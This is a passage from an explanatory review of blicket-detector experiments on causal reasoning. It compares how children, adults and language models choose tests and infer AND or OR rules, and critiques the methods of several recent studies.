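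Researchers could also ask a model whether anyone can tell which lever raises the duck. Answering requires an explicit judgement about the evidence, which the children never had to make while playing. In Köksal's study, about half of 5- and 6-year-olds could make such a judgement, and a later experiment tested whether this ability is related to choosing a good test.

Moeller, Sodian and Sobel (2022), in *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 57 children aged 3 to 6 both kinds of problem. They used a box that lit up for certain toy bricks, called "tomas", and first showed the children that one toma was enough to light the box. In the judgement task, a stick of four bricks glued together lit the box, and the experimenter asked the children whether they could know for sure which bricks were tomas.

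In the choice task, a stick made of bricks X and Y lit the box, and the children had to pick another stick to help them find out about X. One stick kept Y but had a new brick in place of X, and the other had two new bricks. If the stick with Y fails to light the box, Y did not light it earlier, so X must have. If the stick with two new bricks fails, the child learns nothing about X. A harder version had three bricks per stick and three sticks to choose from.

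| Task | Correct | Correct with a good reason | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that nobody can know which bricks are tomas | 39% | 22% | Not reported |
| Choose the controlled test, two bricks | 66% | 30% | 50% |
| Choose the controlled test, three bricks | 43% | 22% | 33% |

Children who recognised that the evidence was confounded were not reliably better at choosing the controlled test. With 57 children, the study could have missed a modest link, but it does not support the idea that the two tasks measure a single ability. Older children did better on the judgement task but not at choosing a test. In the two-brick version, younger children chose correctly slightly more often than older children, perhaps because they preferred the stick that looked more like the original.

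The children also had to interpret the result of their test, which was always that the box stayed dark. Those who had chosen the controlled test were no more likely to conclude that X was a toma than those who had chosen the uninformative one. Only children who could also give a good reason for their choice did better. Moeller and colleagues suggest that young children may partly understand controlled comparisons without realising why they need them.

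A correct multiple-choice answer from a language model raises the same doubts. A model might pick "press one lever at a time" without detecting that the earlier evidence was confounded, or pick "you can't tell" without being able to find an experiment that would separate the causes. A benchmark should test these two abilities separately and report both scores.

Written tests could also recover part of the original design by using matched pairs of questions with the same answer options. One question would describe both levers moving together, and the other would describe each lever moving alone. A model that recommends testing the levers separately in both cases may have learned only that this is usually good advice. A model shows the kind of sensitivity that Schulz and Bonawitz found in children only if its answer changes with the evidence.

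### Pictures instead of words

Dhole acknowledges that pictures might suit the blicket task better than words. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, used pictures to test five models that accept both images and text. Their tasks came from research on causal perception and intuitive physics, the everyday understanding of how objects move and fall. They compared the models with adults, and none of the tasks involved confounded evidence.

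In the simplest task, the models judged from photographs whether block towers were stable. OpenAI's GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came close to reliably beating chance. People were right only about 66% of the time.

In another task, models saw pictures of towers like those in the game Jenga and had to say how many blocks would fall if someone removed a particular one. GPT-4V and Fuyu, a much smaller model, beat a simple baseline and came close to human accuracy. But when asked to rate how responsible the block was for keeping the others up, on a scale from 0 to 100, four of the five models gave the same answer for every picture. Fuyu and Claude 3 Opus answered 100, and the other two answered 50.

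The third task is derived from Albert Michotte's experiments on how people see one object cause another to move. The pictures showed two balls, arrows marking their paths, and a gate. The models rated whether ball B would have gone through the gate if ball A had not been there. This tests causal judgment directly, since A made a difference only if the outcome would have changed without it. GPT-4V answered 100 every time. Fuyu's ratings were the closest to people's, but people's ratings were much closer to one another than to Fuyu's.

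Most of the models also had trouble saying which way the balls were moving, although the instructions explained what the arrows meant. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that poor basic vision partly explains the weak results. The response format may have lowered the scores further. Claude 3 Opus could reply with at most three to six tokens, depending on the task, which left no room to reason in writing. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores do not measure what current models can do with the same pictures.

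## Tests in which the model chooses its own experiments

A child playing with a blicket detector decides what to put on it. A test that gives a program the same freedom measures both how well it chooses experiments and how well it interprets the results, which are partly separate skills in children. The final score doesn't show which skill was lacking, so the more useful studies also record what the program tried.

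### The virtual detector

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, built an on-screen blicket detector, which 85 children aged 4 and 5 explored at a science museum. It has three objects and follows either an OR rule or an AND rule. The seven possible actions are putting each object on the machine, taking each one off, and checking whether the machine lights up.

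A few months later, Kosoy and colleagues turned this detector into a benchmark for learning programs. A program can explore for any length of time before it starts a quiz, in which it labels each object as a blicket or not. The maximum score is 3.

The researchers first trained two standard reinforcement learning methods, A2C and PPO2, for up to 3 million steps, or about 120,000 games. PPO2 learned faster in almost every version. Programs that could remember earlier steps clearly beat those that could not, as expected when the answer depends on comparing several trials.

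But there were only six problems, with three possible sets of blickets under each rule, so a program could memorise them. Kosoy and colleagues checked for this by leaving some problems out of the training, in some cases every problem with one of the rules. None of the programs did well on the omitted problems. They quickly learned to tell an OR machine from an AND machine, but could not work out which objects were blickets. The researchers add that six problems may be too few to learn a general method from.

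Their simplest learner, tabular Q-learning, keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation, where each situation includes the full history of tests so far. It reached the maximum score on the six familiar problems after an average of 70 games and 292 steps. It can't handle situations missing from its table, so the researchers did not try it on new problems. A perfect score on the familiar problems is therefore possible through memorising, without any general method for finding blickets.

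Kosoy and colleagues also trained programs on recordings of other programs' games. Behaviour cloning copies what the recorded player did in the same situation. A decision transformer also takes into account the score it is aiming for. These are their average scores out of 3:

| Recorded games | Decision transformer | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Random play, at least 5 steps before the quiz | 2.06 | −0.16 |
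| Random play, at least 10 steps | 2.16 | 0.14 |
| Random play, at least 15 steps | 2.37 | 0.04 |
| Play by the best PPO2 program | 0.74 | 0.12 |

A random player has an even chance of starting the quiz at every step, so three quarters of its games reach the quiz within two steps. When the random player had to explore for at least five steps, the decision transformer trained on its games scored 2.06, up from 0.16. The transformer learned more from long random games than from games played by a trained program, so its low scores came mainly from a lack of evidence in the recordings. Behaviour cloning scored near zero whatever it was trained on. The researchers say copying doesn't help because the same observation calls for different actions under different rules.

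The two language models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, did not choose any tests. Instead, the researchers described a full set of trials in words and asked which objects were blickets. PaLM named exactly the right objects in 4 of its 8 answers. GPT-3 did so in none of its 4, because it always added wrong objects, including some that belonged to other machines in the story. When the prompt contained enough evidence about the two kinds of machine, the models picked the right kind in 5 of 6 answers. With only one answer per condition, these results are little more than anecdotal evidence about two models from 2022.

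### A text game with up to eight objects

The text game by GX-Chen and colleagues lets language models run the tests themselves, moving one object per step. Each game has four or eight objects, two of which are blickets, and the model has up to 32 steps but can stop earlier. Each object has a one in ten chance of starting on the machine and otherwise starts on the floor.

The researchers compared the models with two simple programs. One moves objects at random and guesses the answers. The other, which they call an oracle, calculates the expected information gain of every possible move and makes the move with the highest. It looks only one step ahead, so it may not be perfect, but it solved every trial under both rules.

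The language models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, all did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the AND rule than under the OR rule. They did worst with eight objects and the AND rule. For the main comparison, the researchers tried several task descriptions and prompting styles and reported the best combination for each model, so the results are more likely to overstate the models' ability than to understate it.

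To see how well the models explored, GX-Chen and colleagues counted how many of the possible explanations (512 with eight objects) still fitted the evidence at the end of a trial. They report the result as a fraction, where 1 means that a single explanation is left. The fractions look high even for poor exploration, so the table converts them into the average number of explanations left:

| Explorer, eight objects | OR rule | AND rule |
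|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97 | 104 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |

GPT-4o's fraction under the AND rule was 0.924, which still left about 40 explanations. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, explored no better than chance under the AND rule, and GPT-4o mini explored worse than chance under both rules. These are averages over trials that varied a lot, so a few very bad trials could account for much of the difference.

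The random program also had the advantage of always using all 32 steps, while the models could choose to stop early. In one set of trials, GPT-4o stopped after about 18 or 19 steps. A model that stops with dozens of explanations still possible has made a mistake, but the mistake is partly in when it stopped, not only in which tests it ran.

Across all the combinations of model, prompt and rule with eight objects, the information a model gained had a rank correlation of 0.76 with its accuracy. The number of different object combinations it tried had a correlation of only 0.33. The bead experiments with children showed a similar pattern. The 0.76 reflects more than the benefit of good exploration, because it pools the two rules, and the models both gained less information and scored lower under the AND rule. Stronger models may also be better at both exploring and drawing conclusions, without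 one causing the other.

Longer answers tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.30). Under the AND rule, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini eliminated explanations more slowly when set to reason more. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that these models may be too closely fitted to the tasks they were trained on, or that extra reasoning may strengthen an existing preference for OR rules, but they did not test either idea.

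In one trial, DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong answer because it chose a poor set of tests. The machine followed an AND rule, and the blickets were objects 5 and 7. With object 0 already on the machine, the model added objects 1 to 7 one at a time, and the light came on only when it added object 7. It took object 7 off and the light went out, then put it back and the light returned. It concluded that object 7 was the only blicket and that one blicket was probably enough to turn on the light.

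On that evidence, 129 explanations were still possible. Object 7 could be the only blicket under an OR rule, or it could belong to any of 128 sets of blickets under an AND rule. Taking off any other object while leaving object 7 in place would have ruled out about half of these explanations. The model chose the one with the OR rule.

### GPT-5 and adults on the same problems

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six language models a similar game with four objects, two of which were blickets. They called the blickets "nexioms" to limit the influence of earlier blicket research. Players could set up any combination of objects before testing it. To succeed, they had to name exactly the right objects and the right rule, which a random guess would do about once in 32 attempts.

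Each model played 24 trials under each rule. The adults played one game each, 51 under each rule. These are the numbers of successes:

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
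| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 beat the average adult under the AND rule. If the trials were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the 24 trials were six arrangements of the blickets, each played four times with the models' randomness setting at zero, so some may have been near copies of one another. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5 did at least as well as the average adult than that it did better.

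Samiei and colleagues emphasise another comparison, in which even strong models fall short of "top humans" under the AND rule. They define top humans as participants who got both the objects and the rule right. This comparison is circular because any group selected for perfect answers will have perfect accuracy, as GPT-5 would if only its 22 successful trials were counted.

The definition also doesn't explain why only six adults count as top humans when thirty-four got everything right under the AND rule. The researchers must have used some further criterion. If they chose the people who needed the fewest tests, the group's efficiency also follows from how it was selected. In successful AND trials, the top humans ran 8.5 tests on average, GPT-5 ran 10.4, and successful adults as a whole ran 11.2, so GPT-5 was no less efficient than the average adult who solved the problem.

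For the other models, the most striking result is the gap between the OR and AND rules. Deepseek-reasoner never failed under OR but failed two times in three under AND. It could clearly play the game and run useful tests, so a general weakness at causal reasoning does not explain its scores.

### Is the AND rule harder?

The two research teams disagree about why scores are lower under the AND rule. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the models. With eight objects, their oracle needed an average of 12.7 steps for the AND rule and 14.6 for the OR rule, so they conclude that the AND rule is no harder in itself. Samiei and colleagues argue that AND rules require more tests. If A turns on the machine by itself, A must be a blicket, but if A and B turn it on together, the blicket could be A, B or both.

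When a player can try any combination of objects, every test under one rule has an equally informative counterpart under the other. Under the OR rule, the machine is on if any blicket is present. Swapping "present" with "absent" and "on" with "off" gives the AND rule, under which the machine is off if any blicket is absent. The counterpart of a test therefore uses only the objects that the original test left off the machine, and "off" in one test is equivalent to "on" in the other.

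Four objects have 15 possible sets of blickets, leaving out the empty set, so there are 30 explanations with two rules. This is how many remain after one test:

| Test | Result | OR explanations left | AND explanations left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | On | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Everything except A | Off | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| A alone | Off | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Everything except A | On | 14 | 7 | 21 |

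Each of the first two results proves that A is a blicket and leaves nine possible explanations. Samiei and colleagues compare a very informative result under the OR rule with a less informative one under the AND rule. The fair comparison would pair "A alone turns it on" with "taking away A turns it off".

If all 30 explanations are equally likely, the best first test is to put two objects on the machine together. Its expected information gain is one bit, because 15 explanations remain whether the machine lights up or not. Testing one object, or all but one, has an expected gain of 0.88 bits. The two-object test is also symmetric, with two objects on the machine and two off, so it favours neither rule.

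The rules become unequal when a player starts with single objects, as many people naturally would. Suppose A and B are the blickets, and the player runs four tests before thinking about what to do next:

| First four tests | Explanations left under the OR rule | Explanations left under the AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each object alone | 1 | 11 |
| Everything except one object, for each object | 11 | 1 |

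Testing each of the four objects alone solves the problem under the OR rule. Under the AND rule, the machine stays off in all four tests, so the player learns only that it needs at least two blickets. Telling the 11 remaining explanations apart can take four more tests. A player who began by leaving out one object at a time would find the reverse and might conclude that OR rules are harder.

The results of Samiei and colleagues fit this explanation. Under the OR rule, both adults and the stronger models mostly tested one or two objects at a time. Under the AND rule, the average adult moved gradually from single objects to pairs, while the top human performers switched to larger combinations sooner. The extra tests that people and models needed under the AND rule were therefore a result of their search strategy and not a requirement of the rule itself.

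The symmetry is not exact in the game by GX-Chen and colleagues. A player moves one object per step and most objects start on the floor, so testing everything except A requires first putting the other objects on the machine. The random program's results show that this matters, because the program has no bias toward either rule. With eight objects, it left about twice as many possible explanations under the AND rule as under the OR rule. With four objects, where loading the machine takes fewer steps, it left about two under either rule.

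The starting position therefore explains part of the models' difficulty with the AND rule, but most of GPT-4o's difficulty has another source. GPT-4o closed 98% of the gap between the random program's result and a perfect one under the OR rule, but 38% under the AND rule. The oracle began from the same kind of position and solved both. GX-Chen and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the models favour OR explanations. But a model with no preference between the rules would also explore better under the OR rule if it tended to test small groups of objects.

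### Testing against the current guess

An experiment can also be good because it might prove the player wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models run such experiments. Its blicket game has four or eight objects, two or three of which are blickets, and the model can test any combination. Besides the OR and AND rules, the machine can follow an XOR rule, under which it lights up when exactly one blicket is on it. Before every test, the model states its current guess about the blickets and the rule.

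The researchers separated tests in which the machine would turn on if the model's guess was right from tests in which it would stay off. A model that runs only the first kind is relying on positive testing, as many 5- to 7-year-olds did. Models that ran more of the second kind solved more problems.

This correlation is hard to interpret because the balance between the two kinds depends on the model's guess as well as its strategy. With two blickets among four objects, an AND guess predicts "off" for 12 of the 16 possible combinations, while an OR guess predicts "off" for only 4. Two models could choose the same tests and still get very different ratios because one guessed AND more often.

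An experiment with the instructions provides better evidence. The researchers told models to pick a feature of their current guess and test its opposite. These are the shares of 192 problems that models solved with their reasoning mode on:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to test opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 41% | 43% |
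| QwQ-32B | 80% | 82% |

The improvement was statistically reliable for these models as a group, though most of it came from the Qwen3 models. For models without a reasoning mode, or with it turned off, the average score didn't change. Under the ordinary instructions, Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher with reasoning off (64%) than on (57%). With reasoning on, a few sentences of advice raised its score by 29 points, so its score without the advice was a poor measure of what it could work out.

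Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on a different game, where the player proposes sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule such as "all odd". The training examples came from the model's own play after being told to test opposites. After this training, the model solved 77% of the blicket problems without any special advice. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance. The number game doesn't involve causes, so the larger model's original difficulty with blickets seems to have come partly from a general habit of testing its guesses badly.

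The scoring in this study is generous, because a problem counts as solved if any of the model's 45 guesses is right, even if the model later abandons it. With four objects and three rules there are only 45 combinations of rule and blickets, so a program could solve half the problems by listing them all and ignoring the machine. The models don't appear to have done this, since with ordinary instructions those in the table first reached the right answer after about 9 to 13 tests on average. But the scores don't show whether a model knew it had found the answer, and they can't be compared with scores from games in which the model has to commit to one answer.

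### Machines that change or misfire

Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect scores in the study by Alderete and colleagues came from the stricter kind of game, in which the model decides when to stop and submits a single answer. The task was easier in other ways, because the instructions described both the OR and the AND rule in advance and the model had at least 50 moves to investigate three or five objects. The researchers do not report how many trials the 100% is based on.

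Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and no blicket results are known for models released since mid-2026. The standard game would probably reveal little about these newer models, because an older model already passes it every time and it cannot measure further progress. Alderete and colleagues therefore made harder versions and did not warn the model that the machine might behave in unfamiliar ways.

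| What changes | Correct answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| After lighting up three times, the machine switches from an AND rule to one new blicket | 96 of 110 (87%) |
| The right objects work only 70% of the time | 77% |
| The right objects work only in a certain order | 20% |

The first score is misleading because it mostly reflects when the model happened to stop. In 17 of the 110 trials, the model answered before the rule changed, so the old rule was still correct. In another 12, it answered just after the machine had lit up for the third time. The rule had already changed, but the model had seen no evidence of the change, so its answer was bound to be wrong. Those trials account for 12 of its 14 errors. In the other 81 trials, the model saw the machine behave differently, and it found the new rule 79 times.

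The model made more real mistakes after a harder switch, in which the machine changed from an AND rule with two blickets to an AND rule with three, out of five objects. When the model had seen evidence of the change, it found the new rule in 22 of 30 trials. In the other eight, it named every object as a blicket.

One would expect this error from someone who put every object on the machine, saw it light up and did not then remove the objects one at a time. Under the new rule, single objects and pairs do nothing, so the informative tests are those that remove something from the full set. Starting with all five objects on the machine, the model could have identified the blickets in ten moves or fewer by taking each one off and putting it back, and it had 75 moves.

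The model did better when the researchers gave it a written procedure for testing single objects, then combinations, then reviewing the evidence and checking its answer. With the procedure, the model found the new rule in 31 of the 33 trials in which it saw evidence of the change. Alderete and colleagues, who work at the company Amigo AI, developed the procedure over many rounds on this same game, so it may suit this game better than others. When the machine misfired, the model got 77% right with or without the procedure, even though a player only has to repeat the same test a few times to deal with misfires.

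## Whether models err like children or like adults

Most language models in these games did better under an OR rule than an AND rule. In a well-known blicket experiment, adults also leaned towards OR rules, while 4- and 5-year-olds followed the evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describe language models as making adult-like inferences. Whether that description is fair depends on the tasks the adults and children did, and on whether models and adults reach similar answers through similar reasoning.

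### One object that reveals the assumed rule

Lucas and colleagues tested whether people who learn a machine's rule from some objects will apply it to new ones. Their second experiment had 74 children, nearly all aged 4 or 5, and 82 university students. The experimenter said that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, to make it easier to imagine a machine that needs more than one blicket. One group then saw evidence for an AND rule, another saw evidence for an OR rule, and a third saw neither.

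| On the machine | AND training | OR training |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Off | On |
| B alone | Off | Off |
| C alone | Off | On |
| A and B | Off | On |
| A and C | On | On |
| B and C | Off | On |

After two rounds of training with different objects, everyone saw the same trials with three new objects, D, E and F. D alone failed to light up the machine three times, and E alone failed once. Nobody saw F tested alone, but the machine then lit up for D and F together, for all three objects, and for D and F again.

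Under an OR rule, F is a blicket and D is not. If the machine needs two blickets, as it did in the AND training, D must be one as well. The answer about D therefore reveals which rule a person has assumed. These are the shares who called D a blicket:

| Training | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule | 92% | 25% |
| OR rule | 32% | 11% |
| None | 42% | 8% |

The experimenter also asked which objects would turn on the machine. After the AND training, 21 of 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. After the OR training, no child chose more than one.

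After the AND training, 92% of children called D a blicket and 68% called E one, even though each object had been on a lit machine in half of its trials. Children who only counted those trials, or who said yes to everything, would not have produced that difference. Still, 68% is high for an object whose status was uncertain.

To check whether adults favour OR rules only for machines, the researchers told 27 other students a story about flowers that make a toy bear sneeze. After the AND training, none of the students identified flower D as a cause. When asked which flowers to keep away from the bear, 21 chose only F. This second answer is weak evidence of which rule they used, because if D and F are both needed, removing F is enough to stop the sneezing.

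A preference for OR rules doesn't fully explain the adults' answers. In the AND training, neither A nor C activates the machine alone, but the two together do, and no OR rule fits that pattern if the machine never misfires. Anyone who expected the new objects to follow the same rule would have to call D a blicket, however rare they thought AND rules were. Adults who said no must have thought that the machine might be unreliable or that the rule might have changed, or they meant something different by "blicket".

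Lucas and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that allows for unreliable machines. In the version that best matched the adults, one blicket was almost certainly enough to light the machine, while the version that best matched the children allowed a much wider range of rules. Across the experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's answers. But the researchers point out that children would give nearly the same answers if they had the same expectations as adults and moved more readily to unlikely explanations. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) considers both the possibility that growing knowledge may make people less open to new ideas and the possibility that young minds may be more exploratory to begin with.

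### Other ages and countries

Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, repeated the experiment with 266 children and adolescents aged 6 to 14. They combined the results with those of the original preschoolers and adults. After the AND training, the shares who called D a blicket were:

| Age | Called D a blicket |
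|---|---|
| 4 (original study) | 92% |
| 6–7 | 56% |
| 9–11 | 60% |
| 12–14 | 28% |
| Adults (original study) | 25% |

The share fell at about school age and again in adolescence, with no sign of a fall between ages 6 and 11. Steadily gaining experience would more naturally produce a gradual decline.

Adolescents' flexibility depended on the task. In a second task, participants watched dolls play on some toys and avoid others, then explained why. When the evidence pointed to the toy rather than the doll's personality, 12- to 14-year-olds were more likely than 6-year-olds or adults to give an explanation that fitted the evidence. A model that resembles adults on a machine task may therefore not resemble them on questions about people.

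In *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status*, Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2017) used the machine in Lima, Peru, to test 90 children aged 4 and 5 from relatively low-income families and 145 university students. After the AND training, 87% of the children and 10% of the adults called D a "flipo", the invented word used instead of "blicket".

They also tested 200 children in California. At private preschools, 80% called D a blicket after the AND training and 17% did after the OR training. The figures were 73% and 47% in Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families. The Head Start children distinguished the two rules less clearly, mainly because more of them called D a blicket after the OR training. The difference between preschoolers and adults is well replicated, but some preschoolers follow the evidence more closely than others.

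The Peruvian adults' answers during training suggest that they may have reserved the word "flipo" for an object that works alone. After seeing A and C light the machine together, they called these two objects flipos in only about a quarter of their answers, compared with three quarters for the children. If the adults did use the word this way, some could have understood that the machine needed both D and F but still said that D was not a flipo.

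The American adults preferred to use a single object, which is evidence against this explanation in their case. In Peru, 44% of adults chose more than one object, compared with 23% in the American study. But the Spanish question translates as "what should we use" instead of "which of these", and Wente and colleagues considered the wording too different for a fair comparison.

### Models given the same evidence

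GX-Chen and colleagues turned the training and test trials into text and gave them to eight language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The models read the trials, without choosing any tests themselves, and answered "True" or "False" when asked whether D was a blicket.

Most of the models favoured the OR answer, even after the AND training. The human figures came from Gopnik and colleagues, who had taken their preschool and adult data from the original study. For the crucial AND training, the human data therefore come from 25 American children and 28 American adults.

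As with the Peruvian adults, the models' answers about D may depend on how they interpreted "blicket". GX-Chen and colleagues did not ask the models which objects would turn on the machine. A model that answered "False" for D but put both D and F on the machine would have learned the AND rule.

Counting could also produce the adult-like answer. The text version adds objects one at a time, so D fails once more on its own before F is added. D is then present for seven results, three of them "on", and F for three, all "on". A program that answered "True" only for objects with the light on more than half the time would reject D and accept F, regardless of its training.

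Comparing a model's answers after the two kinds of training is therefore more informative than checking whether it answers no for D, because a counting program would give the same answer after both. But this comparison can't distinguish such a program from the Peruvian adults, 11% of whom called D a flipo after the OR training and 10% after the AND training. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have to change the test trials, for example by showing D fail alone only once.

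### How long children and models explore

GX-Chen and colleagues also compared how models and children explore. With three objects, the models generally tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the OR rule. The children, 85 museum visitors whom Kosoy and colleagues had tested on their virtual detector, explored about equally under both rules.

Some of those children had first seen one machine that followed an AND rule and another that followed an OR rule. The others had seen only ambiguous evidence. These are the average numbers of times they checked the machine:

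| What the children had seen | AND machine | OR machine |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of both rules | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| Ambiguous evidence | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| Both groups combined | 12.5 | 12.4 |

The combined averages are almost identical, but the two groups differed in opposite directions. Neither difference is statistically reliable, because individual children varied widely. Even for the combined groups, the data can't rule out an average difference of about three checks in either direction, so they are weak evidence that the rule doesn't affect how children explore.

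Stopping sooner under the OR rule isn't necessarily a bias either, because, as with four objects, a player who prefers neither rule can finish sooner under OR by first testing each object alone. Samiei and colleagues' adult participants also ran fewer tests under the OR rule, 6.4 on average compared with 9.6.

The measures for children and models also differ. A child could put several objects on the detector before checking it once, while a model received a result after every move. After children first lit the detector, the experimenter asked whether they wanted to try anything else, and children in every group played for nearly three minutes or more. They may have spent part of that time enjoying the toy, since they often repeated combinations they had already tried.

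### Adults who choose their own tests

The adults in the original experiment could only watch. To find out how much this mattered, Samiei and colleagues divided 306 adults aged 22 to 35 into three equal groups. One group explored the machine freely. Each person in the second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. Those in the third group proposed their own tests but received the results of another person's tests.

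Half of each group, 51 people, had a machine that followed an AND rule. They had to pick out exactly the right objects and then choose between descriptions of the two rules:

| AND machine | Identified the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explored | 69% | 82% |
| Watched an explorer | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw another person's results | 12% | 57% |

People who explored identified the objects more often than people who watched the same tests. If we treat the two groups as independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The difference in choosing the rule is more directly related to a bias towards OR, but it is smaller and would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

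Even among participants who only watched, 69% chose the AND rule. Adults in the original experiment had to think of the AND rule themselves, because the experiment never described the two rules to them. Describing the rules may account for some of the improvement since 2014. The watchers in the newer study also saw the tests their partners chose, which were often more varied than the fixed sequence in the original.

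The third group's 12% is difficult to interpret. Guessing would produce the right set about 6% of the time, or 17% for someone who assumed there were two blickets. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they choose, but the low score may come from poor evidence as much as from the loss of control. A result from a different test can be misleading, and the paper does not make clear whether these participants knew which objects had produced it. This group also did much worse than the people who watched, although the paper's introduction says that the two groups did equally poorly.

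These results weaken the case for calling the models "adult-like". Adults seem to have more trouble with AND rules when they watch a short demonstration than when they can investigate. The comparison by GX-Chen and colleagues is fair in that both the models and the adults received trials someone else had chosen, but it does not support a general claim that models reason about causes as adults do.

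Samiei and colleagues also claim that language models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. But they ran all 288 model trials as active exploration, so they had no passive trials for comparison. A matched experiment would be easy to run. One copy of a model could explore while another read the same tests and results, and both could answer the same questions.

### Similar errors, different causes

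Models' and people's mistakes differ in their details. Of the 51 adults who explored an AND machine, 17 got the objects, the rule, or both wrong. Eight of those 17 correctly chose the AND rule but picked the wrong objects, so a preference for OR doesn't explain their final answers. When the models picked the wrong objects, they usually misclassified only one, which was less common among people.

An answer that fits an OR rule can also come from misreading the evidence. In one trial reported by GX-Chen and colleagues, objects 2 and 5 were the blickets on an AND machine. GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that object 2 had turned on the machine alone, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. The mistake might have come from an expectation that single objects work, or from a failure to keep track of a long list of trials. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not show how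 it reached its answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that the models' preference for OR comes from human habits of reasoning in their training text, or from later training on human instructions and preferences. They warn that similar behaviour doesn't imply the same internal mechanism. Lucas and colleagues consider it plausible that OR rules really are more common. A model could learn this from accurate descriptions of how things work, without copying human mistakes, and adults could have learned it from experience.

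One experiment supports the idea that the models started out expecting an OR rule too strongly. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model write many possible rules as short computer programs. Software gave each rule equal weight and removed those that did not fit the evidence. With enough rules to start from, the model did as well under AND as under OR. But the instructions told the model to consider only rules that required one blicket or all of them. This mention of the AND rule may have caused part of the improvement, just as describing the rules may have helped the adults.

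Changing the cover story would be an easy way to test models' prior assumptions about the rule. A model that has learned how common each rule is in different settings should favour AND for a device like a microwave and OR for one like a burglar alarm. People may do the same, though, so this result would not show whether the model had learned from facts about devices or from human judgements about them.

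A better experiment would train small language models from scratch on two artificial collections of text. One would describe mostly OR devices, with characters who judge the evidence without favouring either rule. The other would describe mostly AND devices, with characters who wrongly favour OR explanations. After training, the researchers would give each model ambiguous evidence about a new machine. The three explanations make different predictions:

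| Source of the model's answer | Mostly OR devices, unbiased characters | Mostly AND devices, characters biased towards OR |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human judgements | No preference | OR |
| Learning how common each rule is | OR | AND |
| Counting how often D and the light go together | OR | OR |

The researchers would first need to confirm that each model can identify the blickets under both rules when the evidence is clear. Otherwise, a model might answer that D is not a blicket simply because it had not learned the task.

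## What a model's failure on these tests shows

A model that wrongly says object 5 is not a blicket may have run poor tests, or it may have run good tests and misread the results. It may have given too much weight to an OR rule, or left out the possibility of an AND rule. It may also have misunderstood the question. All of these errors can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have to change the task and see whether the model still gets it wrong.

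| Possible cause | Change to the test | Expected result if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor exploration | Supply trials that settle the question | Most errors disappear |
| Faulty inference | Supply trials that settle the question | Errors remain |
| Skewed prior | Make the model treat all explanations as equally likely | Scores under the two rules become similar |
| Missing explanation | Mention it in the instructions | Most errors disappear |
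| Trouble with wording, memory or images | Present the same problem in a simpler form | Most errors disappear |

Most of the experiments so far change more than one of these things at once.

### Supplying the evidence

GX-Chen and colleagues gave four language models records of other players' tests from the eight-object game, then asked which objects were blickets. Some records came from GPT-4o's exploration and others from simple programs. The most useful came from the oracle, the program that always makes the most informative move. Its records leave only one possible explanation, so they contain all the information a model needs to identify the blickets.

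Under the AND rule, all four models did better with the oracle's records than with GPT-4o's. Poor exploration therefore causes some of the failures in the full game. DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, although it had explored no better than chance when it chose its own tests, so its errors in the full game must come mostly from those choices.

GPT-4o, by contrast, was one of the better explorers but still made mistakes with the oracle's records, and it made more of them under the AND rule than under the OR rule. The length of the records doesn't explain the difference, because they were slightly shorter under the AND rule.

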